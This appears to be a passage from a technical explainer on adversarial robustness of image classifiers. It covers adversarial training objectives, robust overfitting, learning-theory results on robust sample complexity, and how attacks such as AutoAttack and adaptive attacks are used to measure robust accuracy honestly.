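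Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that the outer gradient can be misleading if the inner solution is far from optimal, and note that people usually stop the inner search early. The one-number network from the discussion of PGD, with score 4·|x − 0.35| − 0.1, shows how training on a weak attack can make a network less robust. The one-step attack jumped over the valley, from the clean input 0.5 to 0.2, and the answer stayed correct. If the slope 4, the valley's position 0.35 and the offset −0.1 are trainable parameters, one training step on 0.2 with learning rate 0.01 makes the valley slightly shallower but also moves it to about 0.365, closer to the clean input. The smallest successful attack shrinks from 0.125 to about 0.111.

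In real networks, the damage from a poor inner attack can be much worse. When Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks, it reached 95.1% accuracy under that attack, higher than its 90.3% on clean images, but 0.0% under seven steps of PGD. The one-step attack produced such a restricted set of examples that the network could learn to recognise them instead of becoming robust. The researchers saw this at large budgets, but the one-step attack was reasonable to train on at small ones.

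With PGD as the inner attack, the approximation seems good enough to be useful. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the inner search is inexact, but that adversarial training still gives good measured robustness, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

### TRADES and MART

Researchers have proposed many other objectives for A_train. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses two of them, TRADES and MART, as standard baselines alongside plain PGD training. Both add a penalty when an attack changes the model's probabilities. The notation p(x) means the list of probabilities that the model gives to the labels at x, and p_y(x) means the probability it gives to the correct label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) measures how far the probabilities at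 x′ are from those at x, and is 0 if they are the same.

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimises the average of

L(M_θ(x), y) + β · max over x′ in T(x) of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The second corresponds to the part of robust error from inputs that the model classifies correctly until the attacker perturbs them. The developer chooses β, and a higher value favours robustness over clean accuracy.

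The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so it shares a weakness with the prediction-change definition of robust error. At the misclassified toy point (−0.5, 0.5), an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can move the score anywhere from −2.4 to −0.6. The divergence is larger at −0.6 (0.07) than at −2.4 (0.05), so the TRADES attack moves the input toward the correct answer. The penalty then pushes the model to be as wrong at the moved input as it is at the original point, and only the ordinary loss pushes the other way.

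MART, from 2020, treats misclassified examples differently. It finds x′ with a normal cross-entropy attack, which would take the same point to −2.4, and minimises the average of

B(x′, y) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

where B(x′, y) = −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − the highest probability of any wrong label at x′). The first part of B is the cross-entropy, and the second adds to the loss when one wrong label is a strong rival. The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives more weight to the penalty when the model is doing badly on the clean input. It is 0.35 for the toy point (0.5, 0.4) and 0.82 for the misclassified (−0.5, 0.5). λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

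### How robust are the resulting models?

Mądry and colleagues established PGD training as the standard method with their 2017 results. With ordinary training, their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, but only 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack to 45.8%, which they called significant but "still far from satisfactory".

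RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, is the usual place to find the current best result. When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard in July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at the same budget had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. The model is based on a very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained on real images and a great many images made by a generative model. Amini and colleagues then added MeanSparse, a change made after training that replaces the network's internal features with their averages when the two are already close. In the framework's terms, the adversarial training belongs to A_train and MeanSparse can go in A_test.

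The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so this record may reflect a lack of recent entries as much as a limit of the method. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a higher figure. Replacing the final layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares distances to typical members of each class raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang measured both robust figures with a purpose-built set of attacks, so they aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's. The new layer also uses the other images in the batch, which makes the defence harder to test.

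Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. The best model in Bunzel's data had 44.78% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, the best model had 62.12%, but at a budget of only 4/255.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model worse on unaltered inputs. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network lost about eight percentage points. To see how common this is, Bunzel compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary models, first with the best one on record for each dataset and then with ones of the same architecture:

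| Test | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model (points) | Gap to the same architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better guide to how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models often use stronger architectures. It covers only the 90 models for which an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture was available. The comparison is still not a controlled experiment, because the ordinary accuracies come from different papers with different training recipes. About a quarter of the robust models on the first CIFAR-10 test also used extra training data, which probably makes the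 drop look smaller than it would with equal data.

The ten most robust models on the first CIFAR-10 test average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all 98 models there, so better training has improved both robustness and clean accuracy. The most robust model's clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model.

Some of the loss in clean accuracy may come from attacking every training image at full strength. *Robust Alignment* trained a small CIFAR-10 network with weaker perturbations on the images closest to its decision boundary. These were the correctly classified images that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could make the network misclassify. The network's clean accuracy improved and its robustness barely changed. Weakening the perturbations on the other correctly classified images made it much less robust.

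## Does adversarial training lower robust error on new data?

Adversarial training lowers the average worst-case loss on the training set. Robust error is the expected rate of mistakes over the whole data distribution. The loss can fall without robust error falling, because cross-entropy doesn't measure the rate of mistakes and the training set is only a sample. On CIFAR-10, the limited sample is a much bigger problem than the choice of loss. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide network with PGD until it classified practically every attacked training image correctly, but its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%.

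### When the highest loss isn't a mistake

The mismatch between cross-entropy and mistakes is easiest to see from the attacker's side. Suppose a model with ten classes faces an attacker who can choose between two altered inputs. The numbers follow an example from Robey and colleagues:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Highest probability of a wrong class | 0.10 | 0.51 |
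| Model's answer | correct | wrong |
| Cross-entropy | 2.21 | 0.71 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A, where the model's prediction is correct but has low confidence, and misses B, where the prediction is wrong. Better optimisation wouldn't help the attacker find B, because the loss is higher at A.

The size of the problem depends on the number of classes, K. If the loss is below log 2 (0.69), the correct class has more than half the probability, so the answer must be right. If the loss is above log K, the correct class has less than 1/K of the probability, so some other class has more and the answer must be wrong. A right answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one only between these values. The range is 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 to 6.91 for a thousand. With two classes the range vanishes, and maximising cross-entropy is the same as looking for a mistake.

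Robey and colleagues conclude that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained model. That is too strong. A mistake always costs at least log 2, wherever in T(x) it occurs, so an example with any adversarial alteration has a worst-case loss of at least log 2. Averaging over examples gives

robust error ≤ (average worst-case cross-entropy) / log 2

An average of 0.07 therefore limits robust error on those examples to about 10%. The bound holds even if the model classifies the highest-loss input correctly, because it depends only on how large the maximum loss is.

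The bound requires the true maximum loss. PGD may stop below it, so a limit computed from PGD's losses can be too low. The bound is also useless when losses are high. For input A alone, it is 2.21/0.69, or 320%. Finally, the model with the lowest average loss need not have the lowest robust error. Worst-case losses of 0.6 on each of four examples mean no mistakes. Losses of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 2.35 are better by the training objective because their average is slightly lower, at 0.595, but with ten classes the loss of 2.35 guarantees a mistake.

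Ordinary training also has that last weakness, but theorists have shown that minimising a suitable surrogate eventually minimises the error too. It is less clear whether this holds for attacked inputs. Robey and colleagues report that two groups claimed no convex surrogate has the corresponding property for linear models, and that a third group disputed the claim.

### Different objectives for the attacker and the defender

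As a remedy, Robey and colleagues propose having the attacker maximize the margin loss, which is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The margin loss is −0.10 at A and 0.04 at B, so this attacker picks B. If the highest margin loss in T(x) is positive, the input with that loss is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, T(x) contains no adversarial examples.

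The defender keeps cross-entropy, because pushing down an upper bound on mistakes is a sensible thing for a defender to do. Training becomes a problem with two levels:

minimise over θ: (1/m) · Σ L(M_θ(xᵢ*), yᵢ)

where xᵢ* is the input in T(xᵢ) with the highest margin loss

The game is no longer zero-sum, since the two players optimise different quantities. The bound on robust error still holds and is tighter. Whenever an adversarial example exists, xᵢ* is one, so its loss is at least log 2. That loss also can't exceed the maximum loss, which standard adversarial training uses. In the example, the loss is 0.71 instead of 2.21.

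However, the training algorithm's update may not be the true gradient of the new objective. Under Danskin's theorem, the defender can hold the worst input fixed while updating θ, but only if that input maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. Here, that is true only when there are two classes, but the algorithm holds xᵢ* fixed in every case.

To search for xᵢ*, Robey and colleagues use an attack called BETA, for "best targeted attack":

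1. Start one perturbation for each wrong class.
2. Move each perturbation by gradient steps that raise its own class's score relative to the correct class, projecting it back into the ball after every step.
3. Return the perturbation that ends with the highest margin loss.

With ten classes, that is nine searches per image. Training with ten-step BETA therefore takes about eight times as much computation as training with ten-step PGD, and more classes require more computation. Each search can also get stuck below the maximum, just as PGD can.

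BETA measures robustness well. On nine published CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. But a targeted version of Auto-PGD with the same number of steps did as well as BETA or very slightly better on all nine. Both attacks aim at one wrong class at a time, which suggests that the choice of target and loss matters more than the rest of the algorithm.

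In practice, the mismatch seems to make attacks a few percentage points less effective. An ordinary PGD-trained network had 45.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 43.6% under ten steps of BETA. That gap is too small to explain why a network is nearly perfect on attacked training images but wrong on half the attacked test images.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, people usually train for as long as they can, because test performance rarely gets worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test performance does get worse during long adversarial training. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training set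 kept falling.

They saw the same thing on other datasets. These are ℓ∞ results, measured with PGD:

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The final ImageNet figure is noisy, with a spread of about nine points over the last five passes. Robust error rose less under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, from 28.4% to 31.1%.

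Unlike the networks that collapsed after training on one-step attacks, a network with robust overfitting withstands PGD on the training images, but this robustness doesn't carry over to new images.

The sudden drop after the learning rate falls suggested that the schedule might cause the overfitting. Smoother schedules made the curve smoother, but the networks still overfitted, and their best robust error was worse. Network size didn't explain the overfitting either. Wider networks were more robust both at their best and at the end of training, but Rice and colleagues found a clear gap between best and final robust error at every width.

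The simplest fix is early stopping, which means saving the model regularly during training, measuring each saved version's robust error on held-out images, and keeping the best one. The test set shouldn't be used to choose the version because it is supposed to be unseen. Choosing with 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images gave a smaller network 46.9% robust test error, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set.

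Early stopping also explains much of the large improvement that TRADES had seemed to make over plain PGD training. Under the same attack, Rice and colleagues measured 45.0% robust error for the published TRADES model and 43.2% for plain PGD training stopped at its best point. When they ran TRADES training to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

### What else reduces it?

Rice and colleagues tried the usual treatments for overfitting on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, tuning each one:

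| Treatment | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Cutout (blanking out a patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images labelled by another model | 40.2% | 47.1% |

When training ran to the end, none of these methods beat the 46.9% robust error from early stopping. Only the extra images improved much on it, and only when combined with early stopping. The 40.2% figure is a little optimistic because it is the lowest test error at any point in that run, and robust error fluctuated by several points late in training.

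Later work tried other kinds of smoothing, and perturbing the network's weights during training as well as its inputs. Robey and colleagues regard much of this as a collection of heuristics and blame the surrogate loss itself. Their evidence is that training with BETA removes the late decline. For the same small type of network on CIFAR-10, this table gives the lowest accuracy that any of their five attacks reached:

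| Training method | Best saved model | Last model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA clearly helps when training isn't stopped early. With early stopping, its advantage over the best alternative is half a point or less, and it needs several times as much computation.

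The surrogate loss is less convincing as an explanation of robust overfitting. Cutout and mixup also reduce the late decline in robust accuracy, without changing the attacker's loss. And if the surrogate were the cause, two-class problems should not show robust overfitting, since cross-entropy and the margin loss pick the same attacks there. That would take little compute to test, but the experiments with BETA used ten classes.

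### Why robustness can need more data

Extra images were the one treatment that lowered the best robust error substantially, which fits an argument that Schmidt and colleagues had made two years earlier. They studied a simple distribution in which the number of examples needed can be worked out. An input has d numbers, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

x = y·μ + noise

where μ is a fixed vector of length √d that the learner doesn't know, and each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

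For example, let d be 10,000, let every coordinate of μ be 1 or −1, and let σ be 5. A learner who knew μ could use it as the weights of a linear classifier, whose margin on a new input would average 10,000. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.25 could lower that margin by only 0.25·‖μ‖₁, or 2,500, so a very robust classifier exists.

A learner with a single example can use the weights w = y·x, which equal μ plus noise. On unaltered inputs, the margin averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the clean error is below 0.01%. The error is this low because, although each weight is mostly noise, the noise largely cancels over 10,000 coordinates while the signal adds up.

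The noise in the weights doesn't cancel under attack, because the attacker can use every weight, right or wrong, to lower the margin. The sum of absolute weights is about 40,700, and the attack lowers the margin by about 10,200. This is slightly more than the average margin, so robust error is about 53%. Averaging y·x over more examples reduces the noise in the weights. Robust error falls to about 7% with two examples and about 0.03% with four.

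The number of examples needed, four in this case, grows with the dimension. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which keeps the clean problem solvable from one example. With 100 million coordinates and σ = 50, the averaging method needs more than 100 examples to withstand the same attack. For a range of budgets, about ε²·√d examples are enough. They also prove that no learning algorithm can get robust error much below 1/2 with fewer than about ε²·√d / log d examples.

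The gap depends on the data. In their second distribution, every coordinate is exactly 1 or −1 and agrees with the label slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 doesn't, because rounding erases any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step reduced the number of training images needed. That probably helps explain why MNIST was so much easier to defend than CIFAR-10.

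### Which families of models can be learned robustly?

One question in learning theory is whether, for a given family F of models, some algorithm gets close to the best error in F on every possible distribution, given a large enough finite number of examples. For clean error, the answer depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs that models in F can label in every possible way. The toy family sign(w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂) has VC dimension 2. If the VC dimension is finite, empirical risk minimisation achieves this.

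Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning too, whatever the attack space. But the algorithm may have to output a model outside F. They constructed a family with VC dimension 1 for which every "proper" algorithm, one that outputs a member of F, fails however many examples it gets. Adversarial training is proper, because it tries to find the member of F with the lowest worst-case error on the training set.

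The construction uses 3m inputs whose perturbation balls don't overlap, all with the correct label +. Each model in F outputs + everywhere except at its weak spots, which are single altered inputs, one in each of m of the 3m balls, where it outputs −. No two models share a weak spot. The VC dimension of F is only 1, because no pair of altered inputs can get all four combinations of + and −.

Suppose the data come from only 2m of the inputs. One model has all its weak spots in the other m balls, so its robust error is 0. A learner that has seen m examples can avoid models with weak spots near those. But it must still choose a model with m weak spots near inputs it hasn't seen, and it can't tell which of those inputs are in the distribution. On average, the model it chooses is vulnerable on at least a quarter of the distribution.

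A majority vote of any three models in F always outputs +, because no two of them are wrong at the same altered input. The vote therefore has no weak spots, but it isn't in F.

The general algorithm from 2019 was complicated and could need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, replaced it with something close to the three-model vote. The algorithm draws many random samples from the training set, finds a model with the lowest worst-case error on each, and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently analysed a version that keeps or drops each training example by a coin toss. Write v for the VC dimension, r for the tolerated error and δ for the tolerated chance of failure. If some model in F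 has zero robust error, the number of examples needed is at most a constant times

(v + log(1/δ)) / r

If no such model exists, dividing by r² instead gets within r of the best model in F. Ordinary learning needs the same numbers, up to constant factors.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the first case is short enough to sketch. For each training example, consider the vote of all models trained without it, and suppose an attacker can fool that vote on q of the examples:

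1. Fix one successful altered input for each of these q examples. At least half of the models trained without an example are wrong at its altered input, while every model trained with the example is right there.
2. A model that is wrong at k of these inputs was therefore trained without all k examples. Only a fraction 2^(−k) of the possible subsets leave out those k.
3. So each pattern with many mistakes is rare, yet models with many mistakes are common. There must be a great many different patterns.
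4. A family with VC dimension v can't produce that many patterns unless q is at most 60v.

The limit of 60v doesn't depend on the size of the training set. With m examples, the share of left-out examples that an attacker can exploit is at most 60v/m, which shrinks as m grows.

Montasser's vote needs a number of training runs proportional to the dual VC dimension, whereas three runs are enough in ordinary learning. The dual VC dimension equals v for some natural families, such as linear classifiers, but can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. He proves that, for the worst families, any algorithm that uses fewer runs than the dual dimension can fail, no matter how much data it has.

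These theorems are consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robustness needs more data, because the theorems concern the worst distribution for each family of classifiers. Linear classifiers on d numbers have a VC dimension of about d, so the guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to d. On the Gaussian distribution, one example is enough for low clean error and about √d are needed for low robust error, both well within the guarantee. Robust learning can therefore be much harder than ordinary learning on an easy distribution, even though it is no harder in the worst case.

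The guarantee is mostly of no use for deep networks. It assumes an exact minimum of worst-case training error, but PGD training only approximates that minimum, and how closely is unknown. Large networks also have far more parameters than CIFAR-10 has images, and VC dimension tends to grow with the number of parameters, so the bound on error exceeds 1. The algorithm itself can still be used, though it requires training several networks. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether this kind of voting would reduce robust overfitting in practice.

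### Exact statistics under stronger assumptions

Some theorists in 2026 proved more than worst-case bounds, but under stronger assumptions. In September, *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) proved a central limit theorem for Rₙ, the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach on a sample of n examples. The difference between Rₙ and its expected value, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution as n grows, so four times as much data halves the typical fluctuation in Rₙ from one sample to the next.

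The result is centred on the expected value of Rₙ and doesn't show how far that value is from the risk on the true distribution, the gap that matters for new data. A second theorem is centred on the true risk, but only after random noise is added to the inputs of both the sample and the distribution.

Kim and Kwon allow every measurable classifier, so their analysis involves no architecture or training procedure. The loss is one minus the probability given to the correct label. They also replace the hard budget with a cost that rises smoothly with distance, because under a hard budget the lowest risk can jump when the data shift slightly. For example, suppose three equally likely classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with an ℓ1 budget of 1, so that the absolute changes may add up to 1. The attacker can move all three points to the origin, and no classifier gets an error below 2/3. If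 the third point shifts left by any amount, the attacker can no longer make it coincide with the others, and the lowest error falls to 1/3. The theorems also require a unique solution to a related optimisation problem, and the proof of uniqueness covers only two classes.

They also bound how much worse the best classifier for the sample is on the true distribution. In three or more dimensions, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so halving the bound would take about 10^925 times as much data. If images occupy a set of much lower dimension, that dimension replaces d. This may make the bound useful, but only if the lower dimension is known.

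High dimension also limits a result from Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026). *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* compares the most robust two-class classifier with the one that has the lowest clean error. With unrestricted classifiers and well-behaved data, their regions differ by a distance of at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth. This suggests that a flexible enough model can be robust without losing much clean accuracy. But the finite-sample version of the result needs at least about (1/ε)^(Cd) examples, where d is the data's dimension and C is between 1.5 and 3. That is more than any image dataset will ever have.

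These results describe the best classifier for a sample, not the path that training takes. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies that path for generalised linear models, such as least squares and logistic regression, when the data are a mixture of two Gaussian classes and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. As the dimension grows, the random path of stochastic gradient descent approaches a deterministic curve, which one can compute in advance from a system of differential equations.

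For least squares, the effect of the attack has a familiar form. If the prediction misses its target by e, an attacker with budget ε can raise the squared error to

(|e| + ε‖w‖₂)²

The attack therefore penalises large weights, and the penalty is heavier when the error is large. For data from a single Gaussian, Sabelli shows that adversarial training behaves like ordinary least squares with a weight penalty and a learning rate that both adapt during training. As a result, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress toward the most robust weights, even without noise in the targets, whereas ordinary least squares does have such a rate.

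In the linear model, a formula gives the inner maximum, so training can't go wrong because of a weak attack, as it can with a deep network. Sabelli also assumes a fresh example at every step, so the learner has no fixed training set to memorise, and the theory can't reproduce the rise in robust test error that Rice and colleagues observed.

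## How is robust error estimated, and how can the estimate be wrong?

Nobody can attack every input that a data distribution might produce, and no practical attack finds the worst input every time. A tester therefore runs an attack procedure P̃ on n test inputs and counts how many the model gets wrong:

measured robust error = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(M(P̃(xᵢ, yᵢ, M)), yᵢ)

with the same 0–1 loss ℓ as in the definition of robust error. An input that the model gets wrong before any attack counts as a failure from the start.

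The measured robust error can differ from the true robust error in two ways. The first is sampling error, which arises because the n test inputs may be easier or harder than typical ones. If the true error is p, and ignoring attack failures, the measured error falls within about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n) of p in 95% of samples. At 70% robust accuracy, that margin is ±0.9 percentage points with 10,000 inputs, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, and ±2.8 points with 1,000. The margin can be smaller when comparing two models, because both are tested on the same images and only the images on which exactly one model fails affect the difference. If there are 500 such images among 10,000 and the models are about equally good, the margin on the difference is only about ±0.4 points.

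The other is attack error, where P̃ may miss an adversarial example that exists, making the model look more robust than it is. As long as the program checks that every altered input lies in T(x), the attack can't make the model look less robust than it is. More test inputs don't reduce attack error, since an attack that misses a third of the vulnerable inputs will miss about a third of them in a sample of any size. A tester who measures 70% robust accuracy on 10,000 inputs can therefore be fairly confident that the true figure is below 71%, but the test sets no lower limit.

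### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues call the attack error a model's obscurity to that attack:

obscurity = true robust error − robust error that the attack finds

A model can do well in a test because it has few adversarial examples, or because it has many that the attack fails to find. The score is the same in both cases. Nobody can compute obscurity exactly, because the formula contains the true error, but a stronger attack gives a lower limit on it. Uesato and colleagues repeated the kind of test that earlier papers had used for several defences, and then attacked each defence with something better suited to it:

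| Defence | Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | not noticeably lower |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |

PixelDefend uses a generative model, which estimates how likely an image is, to move each input toward more typical images before classifying it. The gradient nearly vanishes as it passes back through this long procedure, so the original test relied on one-step attacks computed on the undefended network. The gradient-free search that had defeated JPEG compression found adversarial examples that those attacks missed. That search was slow and took a lot of computation, so the true accuracy may be even lower than it measured.

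The denoiser had won a competition against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of it. The original test attacked only the classifier, then ran the resulting adversarial examples through the defended system. But the denoiser is itself a neural network, so PGD, an existing attack, could break it by following the gradient through the denoiser and the classifier together.

Uesato and colleagues expected every one of these defences to be obscure except adversarial training. Gradient-free search alone left the adversarially trained model with 51% accuracy, so it was a weaker attack on that model than PGD. They suggest asking, for any new defence, whether the test would have found adversarial examples if there were any. For the denoiser, the answer was clearly no, and one could have worked that out without an experiment.

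### AutoAttack

Finding the right attack for each defence takes skill and time, and the people who propose a defence have little incentive to break it. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone can run without tuning. It combines four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD on the rescaled margin loss, run separately toward each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack that treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and moves toward it, again for nine targets.
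4. Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

An input counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds on it. The combined accuracy is therefore at most that of the best single attack, and it is lower when different attacks succeed on different inputs. The attacks differ on purpose, because each of them does badly on some defence. These are the accuracies that each left on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and on defences by three other groups, led by Pang, Chan and Xiao, at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255:

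| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, margin | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

A tester who used only the cross-entropy attack would have ranked Pang's network far above the others, although the margin attack made it misclassify every image. The margin attack was the most dependable of the four. It never left a model's accuracy more than 12 points above what the best attack left, whereas each of the other three left accuracy at least 59 points above that level on some model.

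The 2020 re-evaluation covered 49 deterministic models and nine randomised ones. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one of the deterministic models. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the model's developers had already attacked it with 180 restarts. All nine randomised models also had lower accuracy than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. Some of the small differences may be sampling error, because several papers had tested only part of the test set, but sampling error can't explain a drop of 30 points.

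The models that held up best all used some form of adversarial training. Their papers had typically overstated robust accuracy by about three points.

### Which models can a leaderboard rank?

A standard attack is useful for a leaderboard only if it works about equally well on every entry. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, therefore set three conditions that a model must meet:

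- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. Otherwise three of AutoAttack's four parts have nothing to follow.
- It gives the same answer every time to the same input. Randomness makes gradients noisy and changes the definition of robust accuracy.
- It runs no optimisation loop while making a prediction. Computing a gradient through such a loop is very expensive or impossible.

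These rules exclude some defences that might be good. They do so because no standard test works reliably across the excluded kinds, so each needs its own attack. Also, uncertified defences of these kinds had mostly turned out to obstruct the attack without improving robustness much.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Xiao's network meets them, but Square Attack lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points after the three gradient attacks had finished. This is suspicious because gradient attacks use more information than Square Attack does. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered the accuracy further, from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack gains more than 0.2 points over the gradient attacks.

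A fixed test also changes who moves first. The defender moves first in the single-attack game, but AutoAttack has been public since 2020, so a developer can try variants of a defence until one does well against it. Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit attacks designed for particular entries, and the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found alongside the accuracy under AutoAttack. The defender moves first again only for entries that someone attacks this way.

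### Checks that catch a failing attack

When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may have a fault, and the two look the same from outside. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected checks that tell them apart. Most of them rest on something that must hold for any working attack:

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Attacks with many steps succeed more often than one-step attacks | A longer search is strictly more powerful, so a worse result points to a bug or a bad step size |
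| Success rises with the budget | A larger ball contains every input in the smaller one |
| With no limit on the change, success reaches 100% | The attacker could simply turn the input into an example of another class |
| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | If success still rises, the search stopped too early |
| White-box attacks beat gradient-free attacks and attacks transferred from a similar model | They use more information, so losing suggests masked gradients |
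| Random search finds nothing that the attack missed | Blind sampling shouldn't beat a directed search |
| The attack succeeds once the defence's random draw is fixed | If it still fails without the randomness, the attack itself is probably at fault |
| The attack succeeds on the same model without its defensive parts | If it doesn't, something other than the defence is obstructing it |
| A new attack breaks defences already known to be weak | It is easy to write an attack that never works on anything |

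The one-number network with score 4·|x − 0.35| − 0.1 shows why one check isn't enough. From the input 0.5, the one-step attack succeeds at a budget of 0.15, where it lands on 0.35, but fails at 0.3, where it overshoots to 0.2. Success falls as the budget grows, so the second check catches the fault. When PGD bounces between 0.3 and 0.4, doubling the number of steps changes nothing, so the attack passes that check even though it misses the inputs the model gets wrong. Those inputs make up a twelfth of the allowed interval, so a random search with 50 tries has about a 99% chance of finding one.

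Random search is much less useful for images, because in thousands of dimensions adversarial examples usually occupy a tiny share of the ball. If random search finds an adversarial example that the attack missed, that is strong evidence that the attack is inadequate, but finding none is only weak evidence that the attack works well.

The checks compare attacks with one another, so a defence can pass them all if every attack misses the same adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore put most weight on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. For example, Uesato and colleagues studied a detector that flags images to which a generative model assigns low likelihood. It caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 1% of clean images. They then added the image's likelihood to the quantity that PGD optimises, so that the attack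 searched for images that were both misclassified and likely. At the same threshold, the detector caught none of the resulting images.

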